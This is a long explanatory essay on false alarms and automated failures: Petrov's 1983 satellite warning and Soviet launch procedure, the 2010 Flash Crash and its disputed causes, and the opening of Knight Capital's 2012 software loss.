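Most of what is known about the next few minutes comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. Chatham House, a London policy institute, used them to reconstruct his decision. The console rated the warning's reliability at the highest level, which made him more suspicious because he did not think a warning could be that reliable in those conditions. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. The operators watching the images saw no sign of a missile. Petrov then telephoned the early-warning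 army's headquarters and reported a false alarm.

He gave several reasons. He did not expect the United States to attack without warning, even at a time of great tension. If it did attack, he thought, it would not send only five missiles or launch them all from one base. He also knew that the satellites were new and unreliable. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. That can hardly have influenced him if, as he told the news agency TASS, he made the call two minutes after the alarm. The radars could not have detected real missiles from Montana until about a quarter of an hour after launch.

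Petrov's interviews contradict one another. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian article, points out that he sometimes said the operators' failure to see a missile had helped him decide, and at other times said the rules forbade him to use their reports. He also gave different reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's health, a dispute over an incomplete logbook and investigators looking for a scapegoat. In Chatham House's version, Petrov checked the other Oko satellites and found that their readings matched the warning, which is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on one satellite's exact position. Such contradictions are common in stories that people retell for decades. They make the details unreliable, but no account disputes that he reported a false alarm.

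Petrov was on duty partly by luck, because he was covering for a sick colleague. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the system's main computer. Blair, who met him, thought Petrov's training had not taught him to treat the computer's assessment as final.

### The odds of an attack

Petrov later said he had put the chance of a real attack at "50/50". Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief given new evidence, shows why his reasons support a much lower figure.

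The rule compares two explanations for what the screen showed, an attack and a malfunction. It multiplies how likely each one was before the alarm by how likely it would be to produce that display. The ratio of the two results gives the odds of an attack versus a malfunction. All the numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Soviet records.

Suppose that on any night in a calm year, the chance of an American attack is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100. An attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles, because the United States would want to destroy the Soviet force on the ground. So suppose that only 1 in 100 attacks would appear as a handful of missiles, while half of all false alarms would.

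- Attack: 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million
- Malfunction: 1/100 × 1/2 = 1 in 200

A malfunction is 50,000 times as likely as an attack.

Now suppose a severe crisis in which the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 100 and nothing else changes. The figure for an attack rises to 1 in 10,000, so a malfunction is only about 50 times as likely, and the chance that the missiles are real is about 2 per cent.

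A display showing a mass attack would be much harder to dismiss. Suppose 9 in 10 real attacks would look like that, but only 1 in 100 false alarms would.

| Chance of an attack that night, before the alarm | Chance that the attack is real if the screen shows five missiles | Chance that it is real if the screen shows a mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 1 in 50,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 (crisis) | 2% | 99% |

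Petrov was lucky in the kind of error he faced. If a computer had shown him something like NORAD's simulated raid of November 1979 during a crisis, the same reasoning would have led him to believe it was real, unless another sensor had shown no attack.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that no attack would begin with only five missiles. An enemy might fire a few first to kill the leadership or blind the radars. If one in four attacks began that way, the chance of a real attack in the crisis example would rise from 2 per cent to about one in three, not far from Petrov's own estimate.

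The choice of starting figure for September 1983 is a matter of judgment. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had been chairman of the KGB in 1981, when he ordered it to watch for preparations for a Western nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that this remained the KGB's main task after he became leader. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably the only general secretary he had served who believed an attack could come at any moment. Even so, Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He probably thought an attack was more likely than Petrov did, but still unlikely on any particular night.

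A duty officer who has to call the alarm real or false should call it false if the chance of an attack is 2 per cent. A national leader might reasonably take precautions at that probability, so the danger also depended on what precautions Soviet leaders had available.

### The preliminary command and Perimeter

Podvig argues that Soviet procedure had several more steps between a false report reaching Andropov and a launch. The popular version of the story leaves these steps out.

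The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically. Podvig thinks it passed through the headquarters of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment then took the same route. Forden and colleagues also thought this possible, since Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. If so, Moscow heard about the alarm regardless of Petrov's opinion of it, and officers at three higher levels could form their own opinions. They could also wait for the radars, which would have detected nothing when the five warheads should have appeared.

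Even if all of them had believed the alarm, the Soviet launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. To change that, the duty officer at the General Staff had to set up a conference call over a dedicated network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command, which connected the channels that would carry a launch order. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory to confirm the attack. The leaders could order a launch only after that, and they could still decide not to. Podvig reports that they might not have responded to a single explosion, on the assumption that it was an accident.

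If Soviet leaders waited, the first explosions might kill everyone with the authority to respond, so the Soviet Union built a backup system called Perimeter. It used special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the missile silos, bypassing the usual chain of command. The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to give that order, provided that it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. According to Podvig, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but it lacked support among the leadership and never went into operation. Writers nonetheless often describe Perimeter as a "Dead Hand" that would fire without a human decision. It is not known how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had.

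This procedure followed from a decision in the late 1960s, when a government commission rejected launch on warning in favour of riding out an attack and then retaliating. The Soviet Union could lose most of its land-based missiles and still retaliate. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Geography also made a fast launch difficult, because the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders. Even with satellites, leaders who wanted a second sensor to confirm an attack would have had to wait until the warheads were close. In the early 1980s planners began preparing for what Podvig calls a launch from under attack, in which surviving missiles would be launched while warheads were still falling. This still required explosions before a launch, whereas American planners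 used almost the same phrase for a launch before the first impact.

According to *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003), Soviet officers expected a "period of tensions", lasting hours or days, before any nuclear war. An apparent attack without one would have looked suspicious at every level of command, as it did to Petrov.

Russia today may not wait as long. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, though Podvig doubts that this has become the preferred option.

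### Was the world at risk?

Others think the alarm was much more dangerous. Blair believed that launch on warning had become central to Soviet planning by then. If he was right, leaders told that missiles were on the way, with only minutes to decide, might well have retaliated before anything exploded. Chatham House wrote that the false alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war, and PBS introduced Forden's account of the false alarms by saying that each side had twice come close to launching.

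Chatham House's own evidence does not support the phrase "very easily". Chatham House accepts that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack rather than on warning, and that a different report from Petrov would probably have led to a preliminary command. Several more things would then have had to go wrong. Blair's strongest argument is that written procedures do not bind frightened leaders. Podvig concedes that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning alone. Andropov feared a surprise attack more than his predecessors had, and nobody knows what he would have done if he had received a confirmed report.

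A preliminary command would have been dangerous in itself. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing one was not especially high because it was not a launch order. Once leaders issued it, a launch order could reach the missiles, and the reserve command post could act if its conditions were met. A second error, such as a false report of a nuclear explosion, would then have mattered far more than before the command.

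PIR Center plays down the danger more than Podvig does. It cites a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said that Oko was still in trial operation and not yet connected to the command system, and that Petrov's only duty was to pass the alarm on. If that is correct, the danger was close to nil. But Lata's account is hard to reconcile with the system's formal acceptance nine months earlier, or with Podvig's account of the alarm reaching the General Staff. PIR Center also dismisses the incident as "an ordinary routine moment", although the military set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister, which it did not do for ordinary faults.

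The written record is too thin to settle the argument. Podvig says there is virtually no documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents, and his own account relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. These sources establish that the alarm happened, that Petrov called it false, and that his superiors took it seriously enough to investigate. There is no evidence that anyone at the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but this doesn't rule it out, since any record would probably still be secret.

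On balance, Podvig's view is more convincing because it rests on a specific procedure, while the opposing view rests mostly on how tense the period was. Petrov probably did not prevent a war single-handedly. But he judged correctly under great pressure, without knowing whether his superiors would catch the error, and his report made it less likely that they would need to.

### Training data in Moscow and a stray alert order

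Two earlier Soviet errors, neither of which started the launch procedure, offer some evidence of what the higher command posts would have done without Petrov. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Far East. To show him how it worked, the commander ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command post, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 operators were using the path of an American missile for calibration, and a computer treated it as real.

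The 1978 alarm closely resembled NORAD's in November 1979, when simulated attack data also reached live displays. It supports Podvig's argument, because the correction came from a level above the site that made the mistake, but that correction came late. American officers dismissed their false attack in less than six minutes, whereas the Soviet alarm lasted until the predicted impact was only minutes away. The 1978 alarm also happened at a calmer time than the autumn of 1983.

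In the mid-1970s, Soviet officers had to decide whether to obey a mistaken order, rather than whether to believe sensor data. A technical fault had automatically ordered the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one of about thirty posts recognised the mistake and ignored the order. The remaining post, which commanded a division, put its unit on alert.

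That is an excellent result for human judgment, but if each of thirty posts independently has a 1 in 30 chance of obeying a false order, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will obey. Good judgment at almost every post is not enough when a single mistaken unit can cause a disaster. In this case a single unit could not, because the order only raised readiness and the missiles still could not be launched without the preliminary command.

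### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the Northern Lights. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

The rocket was larger than any previously launched from the site, and its flight happened to closely resemble that of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Forden and colleagues compared the two flights. The rocket's first two stages fell away too low for the radar to see. Its burnt-out third stage then followed it over the horizon at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage, and its fourth stage climbed like a Trident's second. The nose cones also came off at similar heights. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles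 from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A suspicious officer could have taken it for a weapon meant to explode high above the Earth and blind the radars before the real attack.

This time the satellites helped to correct the radar. Oko was at full strength that day and showed no launches from the American missile fields that a blinding shot could have been meant to hide. But the satellites could not detect launches from submarines, and Forden and colleagues think this may be why Russian officers reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

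The following day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget, the portable terminal Russian leaders would use to issue a preliminary command, to talk to his military chiefs during the incident. His claim is the main reason the rocket launch is known as a near miss, but it may not be true. Podvig found no disinterested and knowledgeable source who confirmed that anyone had activated the terminals that day. He also cites a message from Blair as evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if Yeltsin did use it during the incident, the procedure allowed him to issue at most a preliminary command, and no account claims that he did so.

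Norway had announced the launch in advance, but its notice probably never reached the radar operators. Norway later changed how it sent such notices.

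## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs in the United States reacted to falling prices within fractions of a second, whereas officers in the nuclear alarms had minutes to compare a warning with other evidence before anyone could fire a missile. The main contract on US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and a few companies' shares briefly sold for a cent. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m.

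In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon from trading records and interviews. Their report is still the standard account, although economists have disputed parts of it. All times below are New York time.

### A $4.1 billion sale

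Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5 per cent. Buyers were also becoming scarce in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

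At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a further fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but Posner, citing the New York Times, identified it as Waddell & Reed in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, a notice from the law firm Cooley.

There had been only two single-day sales of this size in the previous twelve months. The same company had made one of them, combining manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it used a single, simpler program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes.

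The rule limited the seller to a small, fixed share of trading so that its sales would have little effect on the price. This usually works, because busy markets usually have many buyers. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, which can be high even when few people want to hold them.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Long-term investors also bought, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares or SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. This passed the selling pressure from futures to shares.

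High-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts. As a group they rarely held more than three or four thousand, so they had little room for more. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts. Their total trading in that period was nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the market's volume. The E-mini and SPY each fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

### How resold contracts made the program sell faster

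High-frequency traders then began buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Each resale added to the volume that the program used to set its pace.

Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute, and the program starts by selling 9 per cent of that, or 1,800. If the buyers keep those contracts, the program's sales add 1,800 to the next volume count. If high-frequency traders instead resell the contracts to one another until each has changed hands ten times, they add 18,000.

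| Minute | Program's sales if each contract changes hands once | Program's sales if each contract changes hands ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 3,420 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 4,878 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 6,190 |

If each contract changes hands ten times, the program more than triples its selling in four minutes, even though no new buyers have arrived who want to keep the contracts.

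If other traders exchange *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, the program's sales per minute approach 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*m*). In the example, they level off at 1,978 contracts when *m* is 1 and at 18,000 when *m* is 10. Once *m* exceeds about 11, sales keep growing, because each minute's sales add enough volume to trigger larger sales in the next.

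Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 on 6 May, high-frequency traders resold nearly all the contracts they bought. They traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Under the 9 per cent rule, the 27,000 trades would justify selling another 2,430 contracts, compared with 18 for the 200 contracts that they kept.

The CFTC and SEC concluded that the program had responded to the higher volume by selling faster, but their figures suggest that it fell behind its target of 9 per cent of trading volume. If 140,000 contracts were a third of the trading between 2:41 and 2:44, the whole market traded roughly 420,000, and the program's target for those three minutes was about 38,000. It sold only about 35,000 in the thirteen minutes from 2:32 to 2:45. The feedback between volume and selling was therefore probably weaker than the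 rule alone would have made it.

### The five-second pause

During the same fifteen seconds of hot-potato trading, the E-mini fell another 1.7 per cent, to its lowest price of the day. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. By 2:45:28 there were bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts. The program had been selling about 2,700 a minute on average, so it alone could have used up every remaining bid in less than half a minute.

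Between 2:32 and 2:45, some long-term investors bought about 50,000 contracts net, roughly ten times as many as in the same thirteen minutes on the previous three days. Others, including the fund company, sold more than 80,000 net, about fifteen times the usual amount. Traders who did not want to hold contracts for long had to absorb the difference.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused E-mini trading for five seconds under a rule called Stop Logic, which is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange paused trading when such a chain was about to push the price outside a preset range. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the computer did not match any.

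Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed.

The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program. Before it, each sale had produced a new, lower price, which discouraged bids and could prompt other programs to sell. During the pause, there were no new prices to react to, and bids could build up because sellers could not take them as they arrived. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause.

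The pause did not work by slowing the fund company's program. Five seconds without trading removes only a twelfth of the time over which one-minute volume is counted. The program kept selling until about 2:51, and it sold its last 40,000 contracts, more than half of the order, while prices were rising. The market could evidently absorb a sale of this size once enough buyers were willing to bid.

The timing makes the pause the most likely reason that the fall stopped when it did, although some buyers might have returned anyway because the E-mini was now more than 5 per cent cheaper than at 2:41. The market-wide circuit breakers played no part, because the fall never reached their thresholds. The exchange's rule triggered the pause when the price was about to move too far, so nobody there had to work out what was wrong, whereas NORAD's officers had to recognise that their data were false.

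### One-cent shares

The pause applied only to futures. In the share market, a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45 and continued after the E-mini had started to recover.

Many firms that supplied liquidity had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move, so that staff could check what was happening and decide whether to restart. Staff told the regulators that they had worried about faulty data, exceeding their risk limits and exchanges later cancelling trades. Because so many prices were falling at once, some feared there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices and others withdrew. A few switched to manual trading, but could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded.

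More sell orders also reached the exchanges because firms that normally filled small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending most of those orders there instead. Many were stop-loss orders that falling prices had triggered.

Market makers had to post both a bid and an ask at all times. Those who did not want to trade could comply with "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent for a share or an ask of $100,000. Normally nobody trades at such prices, but that afternoon the better bids and asks vanished, and some orders to trade at any available price went through at the stub quotes. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had been trading at around $40 and briefly sold for a cent.

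Exchange-traded funds, whose own shares trade on an exchange, fared especially badly. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, as they do with index futures. That afternoon they could not rely on the prices of those shares, so they could not tell whether a fund was underpriced.

According to Posner, the Dow at its lowest point was nearly 990 points, or 9.1 per cent, below its opening level. Major indices closed about 3 per cent below the previous day's level.

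### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors traded about 2 billion shares, worth more than $56 billion. Over 98 per cent of those shares traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, were at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel these trades under their rules on "clearly erroneous" prices.

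The exchanges and FINRA chose the 60 per cent threshold for cancelling trades only after the event. An investor whose shares were worth $10,000 at 2:40 p.m. got them back if they had sold at 61 per cent below that price, but lost $5,900 if they had sold at 59 per cent below it.

Exchanges cancelled trades to protect investors from absurd prices, but uncertainty about which trades they would cancel also discouraged some of the buying that could have prevented those prices. If a firm bought shares at half price and quickly resold them, the exchanges might cancel the purchase but not the resale, and the firm would then owe shares it did not have.

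### High-frequency traders and the large seller

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit". His *Crash Cart* (2010) described a market that was short of buyers when the fund company's sale put it "into shock", after which arbitrageurs spread the disruption to other markets. Economists have since tried to measure how much each factor contributed.

Andrei Kirilenko, an economist at the CFTC, and three colleagues had records that linked every E-mini trade to an account. In the December 2010 version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), they sorted the more than 15,000 accounts that traded on 6 May into six groups by how they traded. They classed sixteen accounts as high-frequency traders. The other groups were slower intermediaries, long-term buyers, long-term sellers, opportunistic traders who switched between strategies, and very small traders.

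Kirilenko and colleagues changed their emphasis over the years. In 2011 they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile by the way they responded to the selling. In the 2014 version of the paper, they attributed the traders' contribution to "demanding immediacy", which means insisting on trading at once, ahead of everyone else. For example, when only a few contracts remain for sale at the current price, a fast computer can buy them first and leave slower traders to pay the next, higher price. When prices are falling, it can sell first and leave slower traders to accept a lower price. In the final version, Kirilenko and colleagues compared 6 May with the previous three days and stressed that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern as prices fell.

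These conclusions are compatible, because a firm can follow its usual rules and still make an unusual fall worse. In a presentation of the results, Kirilenko and colleagues showed that high-frequency traders typically sold half of a position in about two minutes. Such traders can pass a contract from a seller to a buyer who arrives a little later, but they were not going to hold tens of thousands of contracts until enough long-term buyers appeared.

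CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, defended the fund company in a statement on 1 October 2010, the day after the official report came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and that the company accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It also called the orders a legitimate way to hedge and noted that the program had sold more than half of its contracts as the market rose.

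The defence shows that the program did not overwhelm the market by itself, and the figure of less than 5 per cent is further evidence that it fell behind its 9 per cent target. But a share of total volume understates the company's role, because high-frequency traders were reselling the same contracts many times. Net sales by long-term investors are a better measure. On the CFTC and SEC figures, the program sold about 35,000 of the roughly 80,000 contracts that long-term sellers sold between 2:32 and 2:45. Without it, their net sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than the 50,000 that long-term buyers bought. This does not prove that there would have been no crash, since some of those buyers may have come only because the price had fallen, but it does make the sale much more important than the 1.3 per cent figure suggests.

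CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash, used trading volume as one indicator to compare the liquidity of the E-mini and SPY. By value, E-mini volume was 300 to 400 per cent greater than SPY volume between 2:30 and 3:00, and close to eight times as large at the peak, around 2:45 to 2:50. Yet at 2:45:28 the E-mini had almost no bids left. The paper, like the fund company's program, mistakenly treated high volume as a sign of high liquidity.

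### Broken links between markets

Arbitrageurs normally link futures, funds and the many exchanges on which US shares trade, so a large seller in one market reaches buyers in all of them. In *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen (2019) offered "suggestive evidence" that this arbitrage had broken down. The seller then had to rely on buyers in the market where it was trading, which made the sale extremely costly.

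INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, described research which found that prices for the same shares on different exchanges stopped matching just before the crash. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

The order of events supports the explanation but does not prove it, because a shortage of buyers could have caused both the price mismatch and the crash, with the mismatch appearing first. The explanation also seems to conflict with the official account, in which arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares and so must have been active. Both accounts could be right about different moments, since the regulators thought that arbitrageurs had absorbed some of the early selling but were later unable or unwilling to buy enough as prices fell faster.

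### The dispute over "toxic" order flow

Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know better than they do where the price is going. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara call such trading toxic and argued that it had been building up before the crash. They measured it with an index called VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading).

To calculate VPIN for the E-mini, they divided trading into "buckets" of 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. For each bucket they estimated how many contracts were traded because someone was eager to buy and how many because someone was eager to sell. The bucket's imbalance is the difference divided by 40,000, so a bucket with 25,000 contracts of buying and 15,000 of selling has an imbalance of 0.25. VPIN is the average imbalance of the last 50 buckets.

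They reported that VPIN had been high all week and had reached its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund company began to sell. López de Prado, who worked at the investment firm Tudor, told a journalist that the measure could have given two hours' warning and would be "much more effective than a circuit breaker". Andersen and Bondarenko later collected this and similar press claims in *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*. The inventors also had a commercial interest in the measure. They had filed a patent application for the algorithm and proposed a futures contract based on it.

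In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011), Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko recalculated the VPIN index from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. They found that it stood at about 0.53 just before the crash. That was high but far from a record, since the index had exceeded that level on 26 earlier days, or about once a month. It reached its record only after the crash was over.

Andersen and Bondarenko also found that heavy trading alone could raise VPIN. The original method counted all of a minute's trading as buying if the price had risen, or as selling if it had fallen. On a normal day a bucket covered many minutes, so buying and selling could partly cancel out. Around the crash, traders exchanged more than 40,000 contracts in a single minute, so a whole bucket could fall within one minute and have the maximum imbalance of 1, even if buying and selling were equal. When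 they classified trades in blocks of equal volume instead of minutes, a higher VPIN was followed by smaller price swings, the opposite of what its inventors claimed.

The result also depended on where the first bucket began. They calculated 400 versions of the index for the day of the crash, each starting 100 contracts later than the last. When the crash began, the values ranged from 0.52 to 0.56, and none was a record.

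Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied in a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and conclusions they had never drawn. They also said that independent research supported the measure. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) answered in *Reflecting on the VPIN dispute* that VPIN is bound to move with trading volume and volatility because of how it is calculated. Once they controlled for both, it did not help predict future volatility. They had also tested VPIN with the newer way of classifying trades that its inventors preferred, and VPIN had not reached a record before the crash in that version either.

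Andersen and Bondarenko make the stronger case, that VPIN gave no useful warning of the crash. An alarm set at VPIN's level just before the crash would have gone off on 26 earlier days without a flash crash following. A trader who saw the alarm on 6 May would have had good reason to ignore it, much as Petrov had to distrust the missile warning on his screen.

The broader idea that one-sided selling drove market makers away could still be right. When Andersen and Bondarenko let buying and selling offset each other across buckets, they found that selling increasingly outweighed buying from about 1 p.m. The imbalance grew noticeably just after 2 p.m. and jumped in the last two or three minutes of the fall. They found this pattern intriguing but warned that it might only describe the fall in prices, not help predict one.

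### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, at the request of the United States. US authorities accused him of spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The official 2010 report had not mentioned him.

According to the charges, Sarao used a program to place several large sell orders a little above the current E-mini price. When the price moved, the program moved the orders too, so they were unlikely to be filled. Other traders who saw what looked like heavy selling might lower their own prices, which allowed Sarao to profit from smaller, genuine trades. On 6 May 2010 he ran the program for more than two hours, with up to about $200 million of sell orders on display. Prosecutors said he made about $879,000 that day. The CFTC argued that his orders contributed to an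 imbalance between buyers and sellers, and that this imbalance was one of the conditions that led to the crash.

Sarao is highly unlikely to have caused the crash. By the authorities' own account, he switched his program off at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many other days when no crash followed. His large orders were meant never to be filled. They may have weakened the market slightly by discouraging some buyers, but the fund company's program had sold $1.9 billion of contracts by 2:45.

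Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. Neither charge required proof that he had caused the crash. In January 2020 a Chicago judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them with other cases.

### How much harm the crash did

The lasting financial harm was small compared with the size of the fall. Major indices closed about 3 per cent down, and the Dow was already down about 2.5 per cent before the fund company started selling. No major financial firm collapsed as a result.

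Some investors still lost money permanently. Perhaps as many as 40 million shares, or 2 per cent of the 2 billion traded between 2:40 and 3:00, changed hands more than 10 per cent away from their earlier price. The exchanges cancelled only the trades that were at least 60 per cent away. The remaining losses were mostly transfers from investors who sold too cheaply to those who bought from them. Some of these losses fell on small investors who had placed stop-loss orders to protect themselves. The fund company also lost money by selling hastily, about $41 million for every 1 per cent off its average selling price.

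Most of the crash was over within twenty minutes, but it could have done severe harm if prices had stayed low. Futures traders have to pay cash when their positions lose value, and investors who borrowed to buy shares may have to repay part of the loan. Those who cannot find the cash must sell, which pushes prices down further and forces others to sell. A fall lasting hours could have ruined firms in this way.

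It is hard to say how likely that was. A fall lasting hours was probably unlikely, because buyers returned within seconds of the pause and nothing had happened to the companies to justify the lower prices. The time of day also helped, since the E-mini reached its low 75 minutes before the share market closed. If it had reached its low at 3:58 p.m., mutual funds might have had to value their holdings at distorted closing prices, and investors would have had to wait until the next morning for normal trading to correct them.

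## The collapse of Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's collapse began with a fault in its own software, whereas the Flash Crash grew out of many firms' programs reacting to one another. Knight was a broker and market maker in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012, its computers made more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares, nearly all of them by mistake. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

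The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The facts and figures about the failure come from this order unless another source is named.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight sent many of its orders to the exchanges through a router called SMARS. The router received each customer's order, called the "parent" order, from other parts of Knight's system and sent out one or more "child" orders, depending on how many shares were available in each market.

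On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange launched a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new router software so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new function, Knight's programmers reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if they removed Power Peg from every server, because the flag would still start it on any server that had the old code.

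By then Power Peg was also defective. Originally, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely, but this did no harm for seven years because no order activated it.

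Knight began installing the new software on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

### How an order for 100 shares could cost $1 million

Suppose a customer wants to buy 100 shares, and sellers are offering them at $20.00. On the seven updated servers, the router sends a child order for 100 shares, the exchange fills it, and the router stops.

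On the eighth server, the flag starts Power Peg, which also sends a child order for 100 shares, and the exchange fills it. The customer now has all the shares, and another part of Knight's system records the parent order as complete. But that record never reaches the router, and the counter that would have stopped Power Peg is no longer there. Power Peg sends a second order for 100 shares, then a third, and Knight has to pay for the extra shares itself.

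Knight's purchases use up the cheapest offers, so the price rises. If it rises by one cent for every 10,000 shares, it reaches $21.00 by the time Knight has bought a million, at an average of $20.50. When the buying stops, the price drops back to $20.00, since nothing about the company has changed. Knight must then sell a million shares it never wanted. If its sales push the price down at the same rate, to $19.00, it receives an average of $19.50. It has lost $1 a share, or $1 million, on an order originally worth $2,000.

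When the order is to sell, Knight sells shares it does not own at falling prices and later has to buy them back at higher ones.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders, and each led on average to about 19,000 trades in 1.9 million shares and a loss of $2.2 million. When the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

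The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) gave much the same explanation for the loss. International Business Times reported another theory from the market technology firm Nanex, which thought the program was buying at the ask and almost immediately selling at the bid, losing the difference each time. This may have happened in some stocks, but it cannot account for most of the loss. A program that kept selling what it had just bought would have finished with few shares, not with $6.65 billion of positions. Also, 397 million shares allow at most about 200 million such round trips, so the gap between bid and ask would have had to average about $2.30 a share to produce the loss. The gap is usually a few cents in heavily traded stocks.

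### Ninety-seven emails

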